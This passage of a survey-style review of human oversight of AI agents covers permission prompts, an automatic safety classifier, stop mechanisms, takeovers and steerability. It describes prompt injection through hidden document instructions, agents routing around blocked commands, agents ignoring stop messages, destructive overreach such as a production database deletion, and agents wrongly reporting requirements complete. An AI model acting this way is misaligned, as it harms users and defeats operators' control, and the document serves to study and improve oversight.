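The researchers then tested different ways to summarise what the agent had done. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may account for some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still include a badly executed step, which tends to be hard to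 see in a flowchart.

The list later became part of the redesigned display that made people more confident when they accepted wrong answers. Their average confidence in those cases was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. One possible reason is that the display showed a green tick beside each requirement marked complete. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got one.

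### Showing what an action will do

People who check an agent's work carefully may still pay little attention to its requests for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

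Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. Developers reported their own habits, and the survey can't establish causation. Those who inspected diffs, which list exactly what has changed in each file, tended to review several risky types of action more closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps because it gives the developer something concrete to check.

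An ordinary approval prompt may not contain what the operator needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

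Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. The first prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of events. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The sensitivity column is d′, calculated from their pooled results.

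| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 s |

As the prompts improved, people became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and more willing to refuse requests in general. If the people with the short description had been as willing to refuse as those in the last row, but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, they would have refused about 57 percent of unsafe requests. The rest of the rise, to 76 percent, came from better recognition of which requests were unsafe.

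Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a real operator would, which probably made them suspicious. This may partly explain why even the short description led to many more refusals than Anthropic's planted command did.

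Sometimes the record of earlier steps is not enough either, because the danger is in a program the agent is about to run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which a user asked for a specific command and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. One command ran a deployment tool that also replaced the code in a source file with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. An automatic approver blocked both after it received a short report of what each command did in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no lasting damage. The first report included a diff of the overwritten file, and the second showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

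A typical report was about 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, so a person could plausibly read one before deciding. But the approver in these cases was a machine, and a person who had already approved 50 harmless reports might not read the next one.

### Replacing the prompts with a classifier

Anthropic argues for auto mode by comparing it with how people actually use permission prompts. Many users have stopped reading the prompts or found ways to avoid them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Compared with that, a classifier that blocks 89 percent of planted dangers looks like a large improvement, provided it doesn't also block too much ordinary work.

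Anthropic also measured false alarms in the earlier evaluation, where the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 overreaching actions. The classifier's first stage is a fast filter with a deliberately low threshold. It missed only about 7 percent of those actions but flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but let more overreaching actions through. Together, the two stages have a sensitivity of about 3.6, far above any plausible figure for the human testers, although the classifier and the testers were tested on different actions.

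Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users could choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

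In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But Willison noted that the classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. One worry is that a malicious software package could include instructions for the agent to download files before running its tests, using a program that actually steals data. Willison doubted any version of auto mode could stop this, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

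Even if auto mode reduces harm, it may not give the operator more effective control, because the classifier detects the danger for them. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and the operator may not notice that anything was wrong. The files that the command would have deleted are safe either way, but an operator who didn't notice has learned nothing that would help with a command the classifier lets through.

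Anthropic's results suggest that people would rarely catch those commands. Anthropic reports that testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked and refused six that it allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Those commands may have looked less dangerous.

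Showing people fewer prompts, so that they can give each one more thought, may not help them catch an agent that oversteps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven. However, a session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter.

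These rates are much higher than 13.6 percent, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. A third group set its own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 81 percent of the rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, the group approved two-thirds of those actions. It blocked only about 40 percent of such actions overall, yet people in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

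Human supervision can still help agents avoid manipulative website designs, such as a box that is already ticked to share personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents avoided more of these designs when a person supervised them, although supervisors' attention narrowed and the work was mentally demanding. Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to important production systems themselves. This is sensible for someone who will read each command closely, but Anthropic's own experiment gives little reason to expect most people to do so late in a long session.

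A classifier for dangerous commands also leaves much of the operator's job undone. It is not meant to block code that ignores refunds, or an experiment with 20 samples instead of 2,000, because writing either file is safe. The best argument for removing most prompts may be that people could use the freed attention to review plans and finished work, where they already push back more often and such a classifier offers little help, though none of these experiments tested whether they would.

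## Stopping the agent in time

An operator who notices a mistake still has to stop the agent before it does more harm. Pressing a stop button only starts a process with several steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The operator decides to stop the agent | They wait to see whether it will correct itself, or ask it to explain first |
| They find the control | It is on another device, or they don't know which word or key works |
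| They send the command | They press a key that means something else at that moment, or their connection is down |
| The software receives it | It treats the command as ordinary conversation or leaves it in a queue |
| The current action ends or aborts | A program that has already started runs to the end |
| Subagents and queued jobs end | The stop reaches only the main agent, or a scheduled job starts the work again |
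| The system comes to rest | Half the files have moved, a service is offline, or nobody knows which changes went through |

Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw probably failed when the software received them, since it seems to have treated them as conversation.

### Racing against the harm

A stop prevents a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to halt < time until the harm is done

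The time needed to stop an agent runs from its first wrong action until it halts. Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong emails, two per second. The operator takes 20 seconds to notice and 5 seconds to decide and find the control. The stop command takes 3 seconds to reach the software, and the agent takes another 10 to halt. In those 38 seconds the agent deletes 76 emails, 50 of them before the operator sends the command. Halving the time to notice would save 20 emails, as many as making the agent halt the instant the command arrived.

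Some harm happens too quickly for any of this to help. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the company's cloud provider removed both the database and the backups stored with it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also records the resulting 30-hour outage. Stopping the agent after that request would not have prevented any of the loss. Operators have to prevent an action like this beforehand, for example by withholding the password that permits it, or recover afterward from a backup the agent can't reach.

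Designers can also give the operator more time. If each email deletion took effect 60 seconds after the agent requested it, and a stop cancelled all pending deletions, the operator in the example would lose nothing. Limiting the agent to one deletion every five seconds would cut the loss from 76 emails to about eight. Both measures slow down legitimate work, but a delay matters little when nothing else depends on the deletion.

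### What to measure

To test a stop, an evaluator can plant a harmful action, have the operator stop the agent, and record five things.

| Measure | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Time from command to last action | 13 seconds |
| Actions taken after the command | 26 deletions |
| Share of stops that hold | Unknown without repeated trials |
| Harm that cannot be undone | Emails that are in neither the trash nor a backup |
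| Time to restore a safe state | Time until the agent can't resume and the recoverable emails are back |

The first two measures start at the stop command, so they leave out the 50 emails that the agent deleted before it. They would also give a perfect score of zero to an agent that deleted a database in one request and then took no further action. The last two measures would expose the problem. At PocketOS, a deletion that took nine seconds led to a 30-hour outage.

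A stop holds if nothing from the run takes effect afterwards. The evaluator has to keep watching after the agent appears to have stopped, because a queued job may be due an hour later. One trial is far too few. Even if all 20 stops in a test hold, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, since a system that fails that often would still pass all 20 trials about one time in 20.

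### Asking the agent to stop, and making it stop

Some stops are messages that the model has to read and obey, while others end the process from outside, regardless of what the model would have done next. Both may look the same to the operator, but they fail for different reasons.

A message takes effect only after the model has processed it. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured this delay for language models directing a humanoid robot. In the basic set-up, three cloud models took a median of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command, and one command in 20 took longer than 8.5 to 13 seconds, depending on the model. A small model running locally took 1.3 seconds, still far too slow for a protective stop, which must work within milliseconds. The paper concludes that separate monitors on the robot should handle anything that urgent. Long sessions can make the delay much longer. In one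 run without caching, which saves a model from reprocessing the whole record each time, the delay rose from 17.6 seconds in early turns to 85 seconds in late ones.

The model also has to comply with the stop message. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent stop messages to six models in the middle of a task. The models stopped in 23 percent of 120 trials, with large differences between models, whereas a program outside the model that ended the run when the message appeared worked in all 120. This result mainly confirms that the program had no bugs, because it prevented the model's next step from running. The messages arrived in the output of a tool, so the 23 percent does not directly measure how often agents obey an order typed into the chat. Newer models may also behave differently.

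Evaluators therefore need to retest whether agents obey a stop message with each new model, at different points in a task and with different wordings. They should record whether the agent acknowledges the message separately from whether it stops, as Munirathinam did. A stop mechanism outside the model needs its own test, with different tools and subagents running when the command arrives. Passing one test is no evidence of passing the other.

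In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) ran the second kind of test on six widely used frameworks for building agents. The tests needed no language model. Khan wrote small programs whose only effect was an entry in a log, cancelled them, and checked whether the entry appeared anyway. In every framework, an action could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In five of them, this happened when a tool was running on a worker thread, which runs alongside the main part of the program and which the cancellation did not reach. Three of the five stopped the same tool cleanly when Khan wrote it in a form they could interrupt, but an operator could not see this difference from the stop button.

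Time limits had similar faults. Some frameworks reported that a tool had timed out, but its action took effect later. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoided this by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt, which suggests that designers can prevent such misleading reports. Khan rates late actions after a cancellation or timeout as less severe than failures of approval prompts, because normally only the action in progress gets through. A single action can still do serious harm, as it did at PocketOS.

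Refusing a permission prompt is another way to stop an agent, but the refusal can come too late. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back one action and let another from the same step go ahead. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, one of the five. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause took effect while the software was waiting for an answer, and none of the 694 that came after the pause did. How often this matters in practice is less clear. It happened in 215 of 1,200 test runs with real models, but on more natural customer service tasks the models made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem.

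Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that checks actions before they take effect. Once the operator cancels the run, the gate blocks all further actions, including those from threads left running. It prevented every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. However, it can't stop actions that bypass it, such as those from a tool with its own connection to the database.

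### Aborting at once or finishing the step

Even a reliable stop can cause problems if it comes at a bad moment. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and pointed out that a stop control's value depends partly on what happens to work in progress. The system might abort immediately, finish the current step, or undo what it has just done.

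Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. If it copies each record and then deletes the original, an immediate abort leaves at worst a duplicate. If it deletes the original first, the same abort could lose a record. Finishing the step would avoid that loss, but a step might also be a single command that deletes 10,000 files. Aborting is better when finishing the step would do more harm than leaving it half done.

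An operator can't work this out in a few seconds, so designers have to settle it in advance. They can keep steps small and group related changes into a transaction, which a database either completes or undoes as a whole. Munirathinam proposes a compromise for stop messages, in which the agent starts nothing new and completes only the minimum needed to leave a safe state. This is sensible, but it relies on the model to judge what the minimum is.

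Many interruptions are meant to be temporary. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while a group of small children walks past, take the wheel for a moment to keep it away from a tree, or tell it to leave more room just this once. The automation resumes after each of these interventions, but not after an emergency stop. Herrmann wants the resumption to be obvious so that nobody forgets to hand control back or wrongly believes they have.

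Users of AI agents also interrupt by changing the request. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on additions, revisions and retractions, all of which leave the agent's earlier progress in place. A retraction can sound like a command to stop, but someone who writes "forget the hotel" while an agent is arranging a trip presumably still wants the flight. A separate button for stopping the whole task removes this ambiguity.

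Feng and colleagues distinguish interruption from takeover, in which the user does the work directly, for example by taking control of the browser the agent was using. A takeover requires more of the operator than a stop does, because they have to continue from wherever the agent left off.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. The studies measured the time from an alert or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

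Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, and about 1.4 seconds faster when the alert included sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal, though few studies tested this. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones.

The sum for an AI agent should not use 2.72 seconds, because most of these drivers were sitting at the controls and heard an alarm. An agent's operator may be in another room and get no alarm when the agent starts deleting the wrong files. Even drivers can be slow when a takeover isn't urgent. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an earlier study in which such takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

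Averages are also a poor basis for deciding how much time people need. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a system built around the average would give many drivers too little time. They recommend allowing the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the driver to act in. In the studies they compared, the recommended allowances left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the 2.65 seconds of the takeover itself. However, drivers may dismiss an alert that comes too early as a false alarm. Studies of agents should therefore report the share of operators who stopped the agent in time, instead of comparing the operators' average time with the deadline.

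The need for a buffer suggests that regaining control is only the start of a good takeover. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 75 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself, artificial fog hid the road from some drivers. Three seconds after the fog cleared, the car in front braked hard. Drivers who had seen nothing of the road took over after 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 seconds for those who had seen everything. But all the groups began to avoid the car ahead after roughly 5 seconds.

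Crashes were more likely when drivers were late to start avoiding the other car, but not when they were slow to take over. In all 16 collisions the driver only braked, while some drivers who started equally late avoided a collision by steering. All 16 happened in the first of two emergencies, so practice may have helped people choose the right response.

Distraction can likewise make a takeover worse without making it slower. In *Is take-over time all that matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that drivers who had been writing an email, reading or watching a video got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as others. But those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane.

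On real roads, the danger often peaks after the driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead. They compared the shortest time to collision (how long until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) in the five seconds before and after the automation switched off, and found that it was shorter afterwards in 78.5 percent of cases. A closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, so this does not show that the drivers made things worse. When drivers braked, the time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off, on average.

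After stopping an AI agent, the operator still has to find out which changes went through, reverse the harmful ones and finish the job. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that evidence of safe recovery should be one condition for giving agents wider powers. An evaluator could test recovery by stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records, handing the work to the operator, and checking every record at the end. A stopped agent usually makes no further changes, so the operator can spend an hour working out what happened, unless the agent has left a service offline and customers are already waiting.

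## Getting the agent to follow instructions and corrections

Stopping an agent prevents further harm, but to get the work done, the operator has to give instructions the agent follows and make corrections that take effect. Steerability is how closely an operator can bring the agent's behaviour to a given goal without causing unwanted changes. It is easily confused with capability, because the operator gets the wrong result whether the agent lacks an ability or has it and does something else.

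### What a model can produce and what a user can get from it

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, found a way to measure steerability separately. They start with the gap between the best result a user could imagine and the result the user gets, and split it into two parts:

best imaginable − obtained = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − obtained)

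The first part is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. Neither gap is enough by itself. A model that could draw only one picture would be nearly useless, but it would have no steerability gap, since every user would get the best it can do.

Measuring the second gap is difficult because an evaluator has to know what the user wants and whether the model can produce it. Vafa and colleagues solve both problems by showing someone an output from the model and asking them to get the same model to reproduce it. The evaluator then knows what the goal is and that the model can produce it.

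In the main experiment, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images from ten image models, with five attempts at each. Other people rated 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10 percent. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

Some of that improvement was probably luck. Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each user's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the target or any of the images. These blind rewrites achieved 52 percent of the users' improvement from first attempt to best when the model had as many tries as the users, and 87 percent when it had 20. Someone who gets a better result after several revisions has therefore not necessarily learned to steer.

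Results for text were similar. In a smaller study, 62 people tried to get five language models to rewrite a news headline to match a target version. Raters were very satisfied with about 18 percent of the results, and the last attempt beat the first in 47 percent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The task was harder than ordinary work because users could not include the target's new words in their prompts, whereas an operator can usually dictate the wording. The models in both studies date from 2022 to 2024, so current ones may do better.

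Letting users choose between options can work better than having them rewrite instructions. In another experiment, users of an older image model chose between suggested variations of a picture instead of describing what they wanted. When the suggestions came from a system trained for the purpose, the final image was closer to the target than the first image was in 74 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for people who rewrote their prompts.

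### Missing the target and changing something else

A single rating of how close a model's output is to what the user wanted doesn't show what kind of error the model made. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error in a task where language models rewrite text. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treats the four scores as a point in a "goal-space". A request is a move from the original text's point to the point the user wants. The steering error is the distance between the point the user wants and the rewritten text's point.

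Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 easier to read without changing its formality. Written as (change in reading difficulty, change in formality), the request is (−0.4, 0). The model's rewrite moves the text by (−0.3, −0.2). It falls 0.1 short on reading difficulty and, as a side effect, makes the text 0.2 less formal. The total error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.

Chang and colleagues then scale the two parts, but not the total error. They divide the shortfall by the size of the request, which gives a *miscalibration* of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Overshooting by 0.1 would give the same score. They divide the side effect by the distance the text moved, √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36, which gives an *orthogonality* of about 0.55. Orthogonality is 0 if the text moved only along the line of the request and 1 if it moved only sideways.

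Because of the scaling, even a tiny change in the wrong direction can have an orthogonality of 1, while a model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects. One small model returned the text unchanged for 13 percent of requests in a simplified version of the task. The published scores are also coarser than those in the example. The prompts use only "slightly", "much" or neither, so the researchers sort changes into matching bands, with boundaries at 0.2 and 0.5. The shortfall in the example would disappear because 0.3 and 0.4 are in the same band.

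The main test had 2,048 requests, each for changes in three of the four properties. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but were not much better at leaving other things alone. Even the model with the fewest side effects, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. It also tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Its median error was 0.535 on requests for harder but less formal text, compared with 0.404 when the two changes went together.

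More careful prompts didn't solve the problem. Training a small model to reduce its steering error worked better, cutting the average error from 0.300 to 0.119 when only reading difficulty and formality counted. But side effects hardly changed, with average orthogonality going from 0.147 to 0.160. Training against side effects alone nearly eliminated them, but the model then missed the requested change by more than it had before training. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the properties are simple enough to measure with a formula, so the results may not apply to newer models or more complex properties. But it will probably remain true that a test that scores only one kind of error can reward a model for making the other kind worse.

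### Counting what an agent changed

An evaluator can compare the mailbox, files or database before and after an agent's run and sort the differences, even though the agent's work has no such clear coordinates. Suppose an operator tells an agent to archive 40 newsletters, delete old advertising and ask before each deletion.

| Measure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Requested changes made | The agent archived 36 of the 40 newsletters |
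| Unrequested changes made | It also archived five receipts and deleted a message from a client |
| Corrections needed | The operator sent three before accepting the result |
| How long the rule lasted | The agent asked before its first eight deletions but not the ninth |

The evaluator should not add these up into one distance, because losing the client's message may matter more than all the newsletters together. The evaluator should also record which changes the operator can undo. Some unrequested changes are necessary. A programmer who asks for a change in one file may be glad that the agent also updated a second file that depended on it. So the evaluator and operator need to agree in advance which changes the request covers.

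The number of corrections is the hardest of the four to interpret. An operator may send only a few because the agent did what they wanted, because they missed its mistakes, or because they gave up and did the job themselves. The count is informative only if someone also checks the finished work.

### Whether a rule still holds later

An agent can obey a rule at first and break it hours later. One cause is context compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier context with a summary and changes how the agent behaves without notice to the operator. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program from its documentation and visible behaviour. The task set three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the agent's summary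 omitted about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting much more often did not measurably change the quality of the finished work. An agent can reread its files if it loses track of what it is building, but a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They also cite an earlier study, mostly of smaller models, in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" remained after compaction only about 17 percent of the time.

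An agent won't necessarily break a rule that the summary omits, since it may never have been inclined to copy the program. An agent can also neglect a rule that is still in its context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents with a standing instruction to run tests after every edit. They follow it for the first few turns and later neglect it. Short reminders during the run helped, especially when the software inserted them as if the user had written them.

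*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) measures persistence by when an agent first breaks a rule and how often it follows the rule after that. Coding agents were given an instruction that applied to each function they wrote, and they broke it at least once in about two-thirds of the runs. In those runs, they typically first broke it at the fourth function but still followed it 55 percent of the time afterwards. A lapse at the very start suggests that the agent never adopted the instruction, while a later one suggests that the instruction's influence weakened.

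For a rule like "ask before deleting", the first lapse may be the only one that matters. If an agent follows the rule 99 percent of the time and lapses are independent, its chance of getting through 100 occasions without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Real lapses probably cluster, for example after a compaction, so an evaluator should set up situations where the rule applies early in the run, late in the run, and after each compaction.

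In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how they would deal with various failures. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy, at 36 percent of those proposed. Adding rules can backfire, however. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) reports that CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code, gain rules and rarely lose them, and that agents become much worse at following instructions as the number grows. A new rule may weaken the existing ones, so it makes sense to prune the file and let software enforce the few rules that matter most.

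### Changing the request partway through

Operators also change what they want while the agent is working. *When Users Change Their Mind* introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark for this with 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, the management pages of an online store, a map, and a shop. In an *addition*, the user supplies a missing detail, such as a route's starting point. In a *revision*, they correct a mistake, such as the wrong date. In a *retraction*, they drop a requirement, such as a price limit.

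The researchers started with tasks that had known answers. For each one, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write a faulty opening request and a later message that repaired it, so that the two together meant the same as the original task. The agent started on the faulty request, and the message arrived 60 percent of the way through the number of actions the agent had taken when nobody interrupted it. These are the success rates that follow from the published results:

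| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The similar results in the three columns don't show equal responsiveness, because Opus sometimes reached the right answer without the repairing message. It did so in 30 percent of the retraction tasks, 13 percent of the additions and 2 percent of the revisions. For example, an agent that never learns that the price limit is gone may still find the right product. Revisions are therefore the clearest test of whether the agent took in the message.

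Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the message. On additions, the average number of actions barely changed, but Opus wrote 8 percent more text and Haiku wrote 44 percent more. Much of the extra text came from runs that failed.

An agent can acknowledge a correction and still fail to act on it. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, and so answer for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and recalculated the route before it answered.

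Timing also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Opus succeeded in 47 percent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came four-fifths of the way through. Over the same range, Sonnet fell from 47 to 42 percent and DeepSeek from 30 to 24 percent. The researchers conclude that smaller models cope worse with late changes, but this needs checking because the published figures for Haiku are identical to DeepSeek's on every website at three of the four message timings, presumably due to a copying error.

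Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that coding agents' failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until recovery is no longer possible. An operator may therefore notice an error too late for a correction to save the work, even if the agent follows it faithfully.

In another version of the test, the request needed three repairs, which arrived one at a time. Opus succeeded in 21 percent of tasks after one repair and 42 percent after all three. Until the third message, the agent was still missing something it needed, so this increase does not show that interrupting an agent more often improves its work. DeepSeek's success rate was 21 percent both before and after the last repair.

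The benchmark never gave an agent the full, correct request from the start, so it lacks an important baseline. Opus's 55 percent on additions would be excellent if it could solve only 58 percent of the original tasks without interruption, but poor if it could solve 90 percent. Dividing the score with interruptions by the score without them would better measure how well an agent handles the change itself. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher.

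Later benchmarks cover other changes to instructions. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) tests whether an agent navigating a physical space can carry out an inserted task and then resume the original one from wherever it has ended up. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice agents in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a user withdrawing one of several requests or asking for one result first. It counts a withdrawal as successful only if the agent cancels the result.

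### What users complain about

Benchmarks can't show which of these problems people run into most. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample to be genuine.

In 38 percent of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for example by carrying on without the approval a developer had required. In 27 percent it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 10 percent it had done more than the developer asked. Some episodes fit more than one group. The only harm in most episodes was lost time and reduced trust in the agent. In about 8.5 percent, the agent damaged the code or another system, and in 11 episodes it did damage that was hard to reverse,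 such as deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

Tang and colleagues attribute only 4 percent of the episodes to lost context, which seems to conflict with the evidence about compaction. They attribute 36 percent to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, but some of these may also be cases of lost context, because a log may not show whether the agent lost an instruction or ignored it. Their model agreed with human experts on the cause in 72 percent of a sample.

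They also report that when an episode was visibly resolved, the developer had to push back in 91 percent of cases, while the agent corrected itself in only 3 percent. The method almost guarantees this gap, because an episode counted only if the developer objected, which mostly left out mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained. The result is therefore not strong evidence that agents rarely fix their own mistakes. The percentages also cover only the 9 percent of episodes that had a visible resolution. Developers often move on without confirming that a problem is fixed, or fix it themselves outside the chat.

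Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 failures in how agents had carried out delegated work. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 13.0 percent of these, departed from the expected course or an agreed plan in 11.5 percent, and went beyond the task in 7.5 percent. The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

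Broken instructions made up a growing share of the episodes in the coding sessions, while failures to follow instructions and plans fell from about 31 to 21 percent of the Reddit reports between January 2025 and June 2026. Both trends can be true because they are shares of different totals. Complaints about wasted time and resources grew on Reddit, which would shrink every other share even if agents broke just as many instructions. In the coding sessions, episodes per user message fell overall, so broken instructions could become a larger share without becoming more common. Neither study counts how many instructions the agents followed, so neither gives a failure rate.

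Complaints also don't show how common a failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed their 73 users a concrete example of each failure and asked which ones they had experienced. How often users reported a failure had almost no correlation with how often it appeared on Reddit. Users also tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice, and the coding sessions would contain those only if a developer had caught them.

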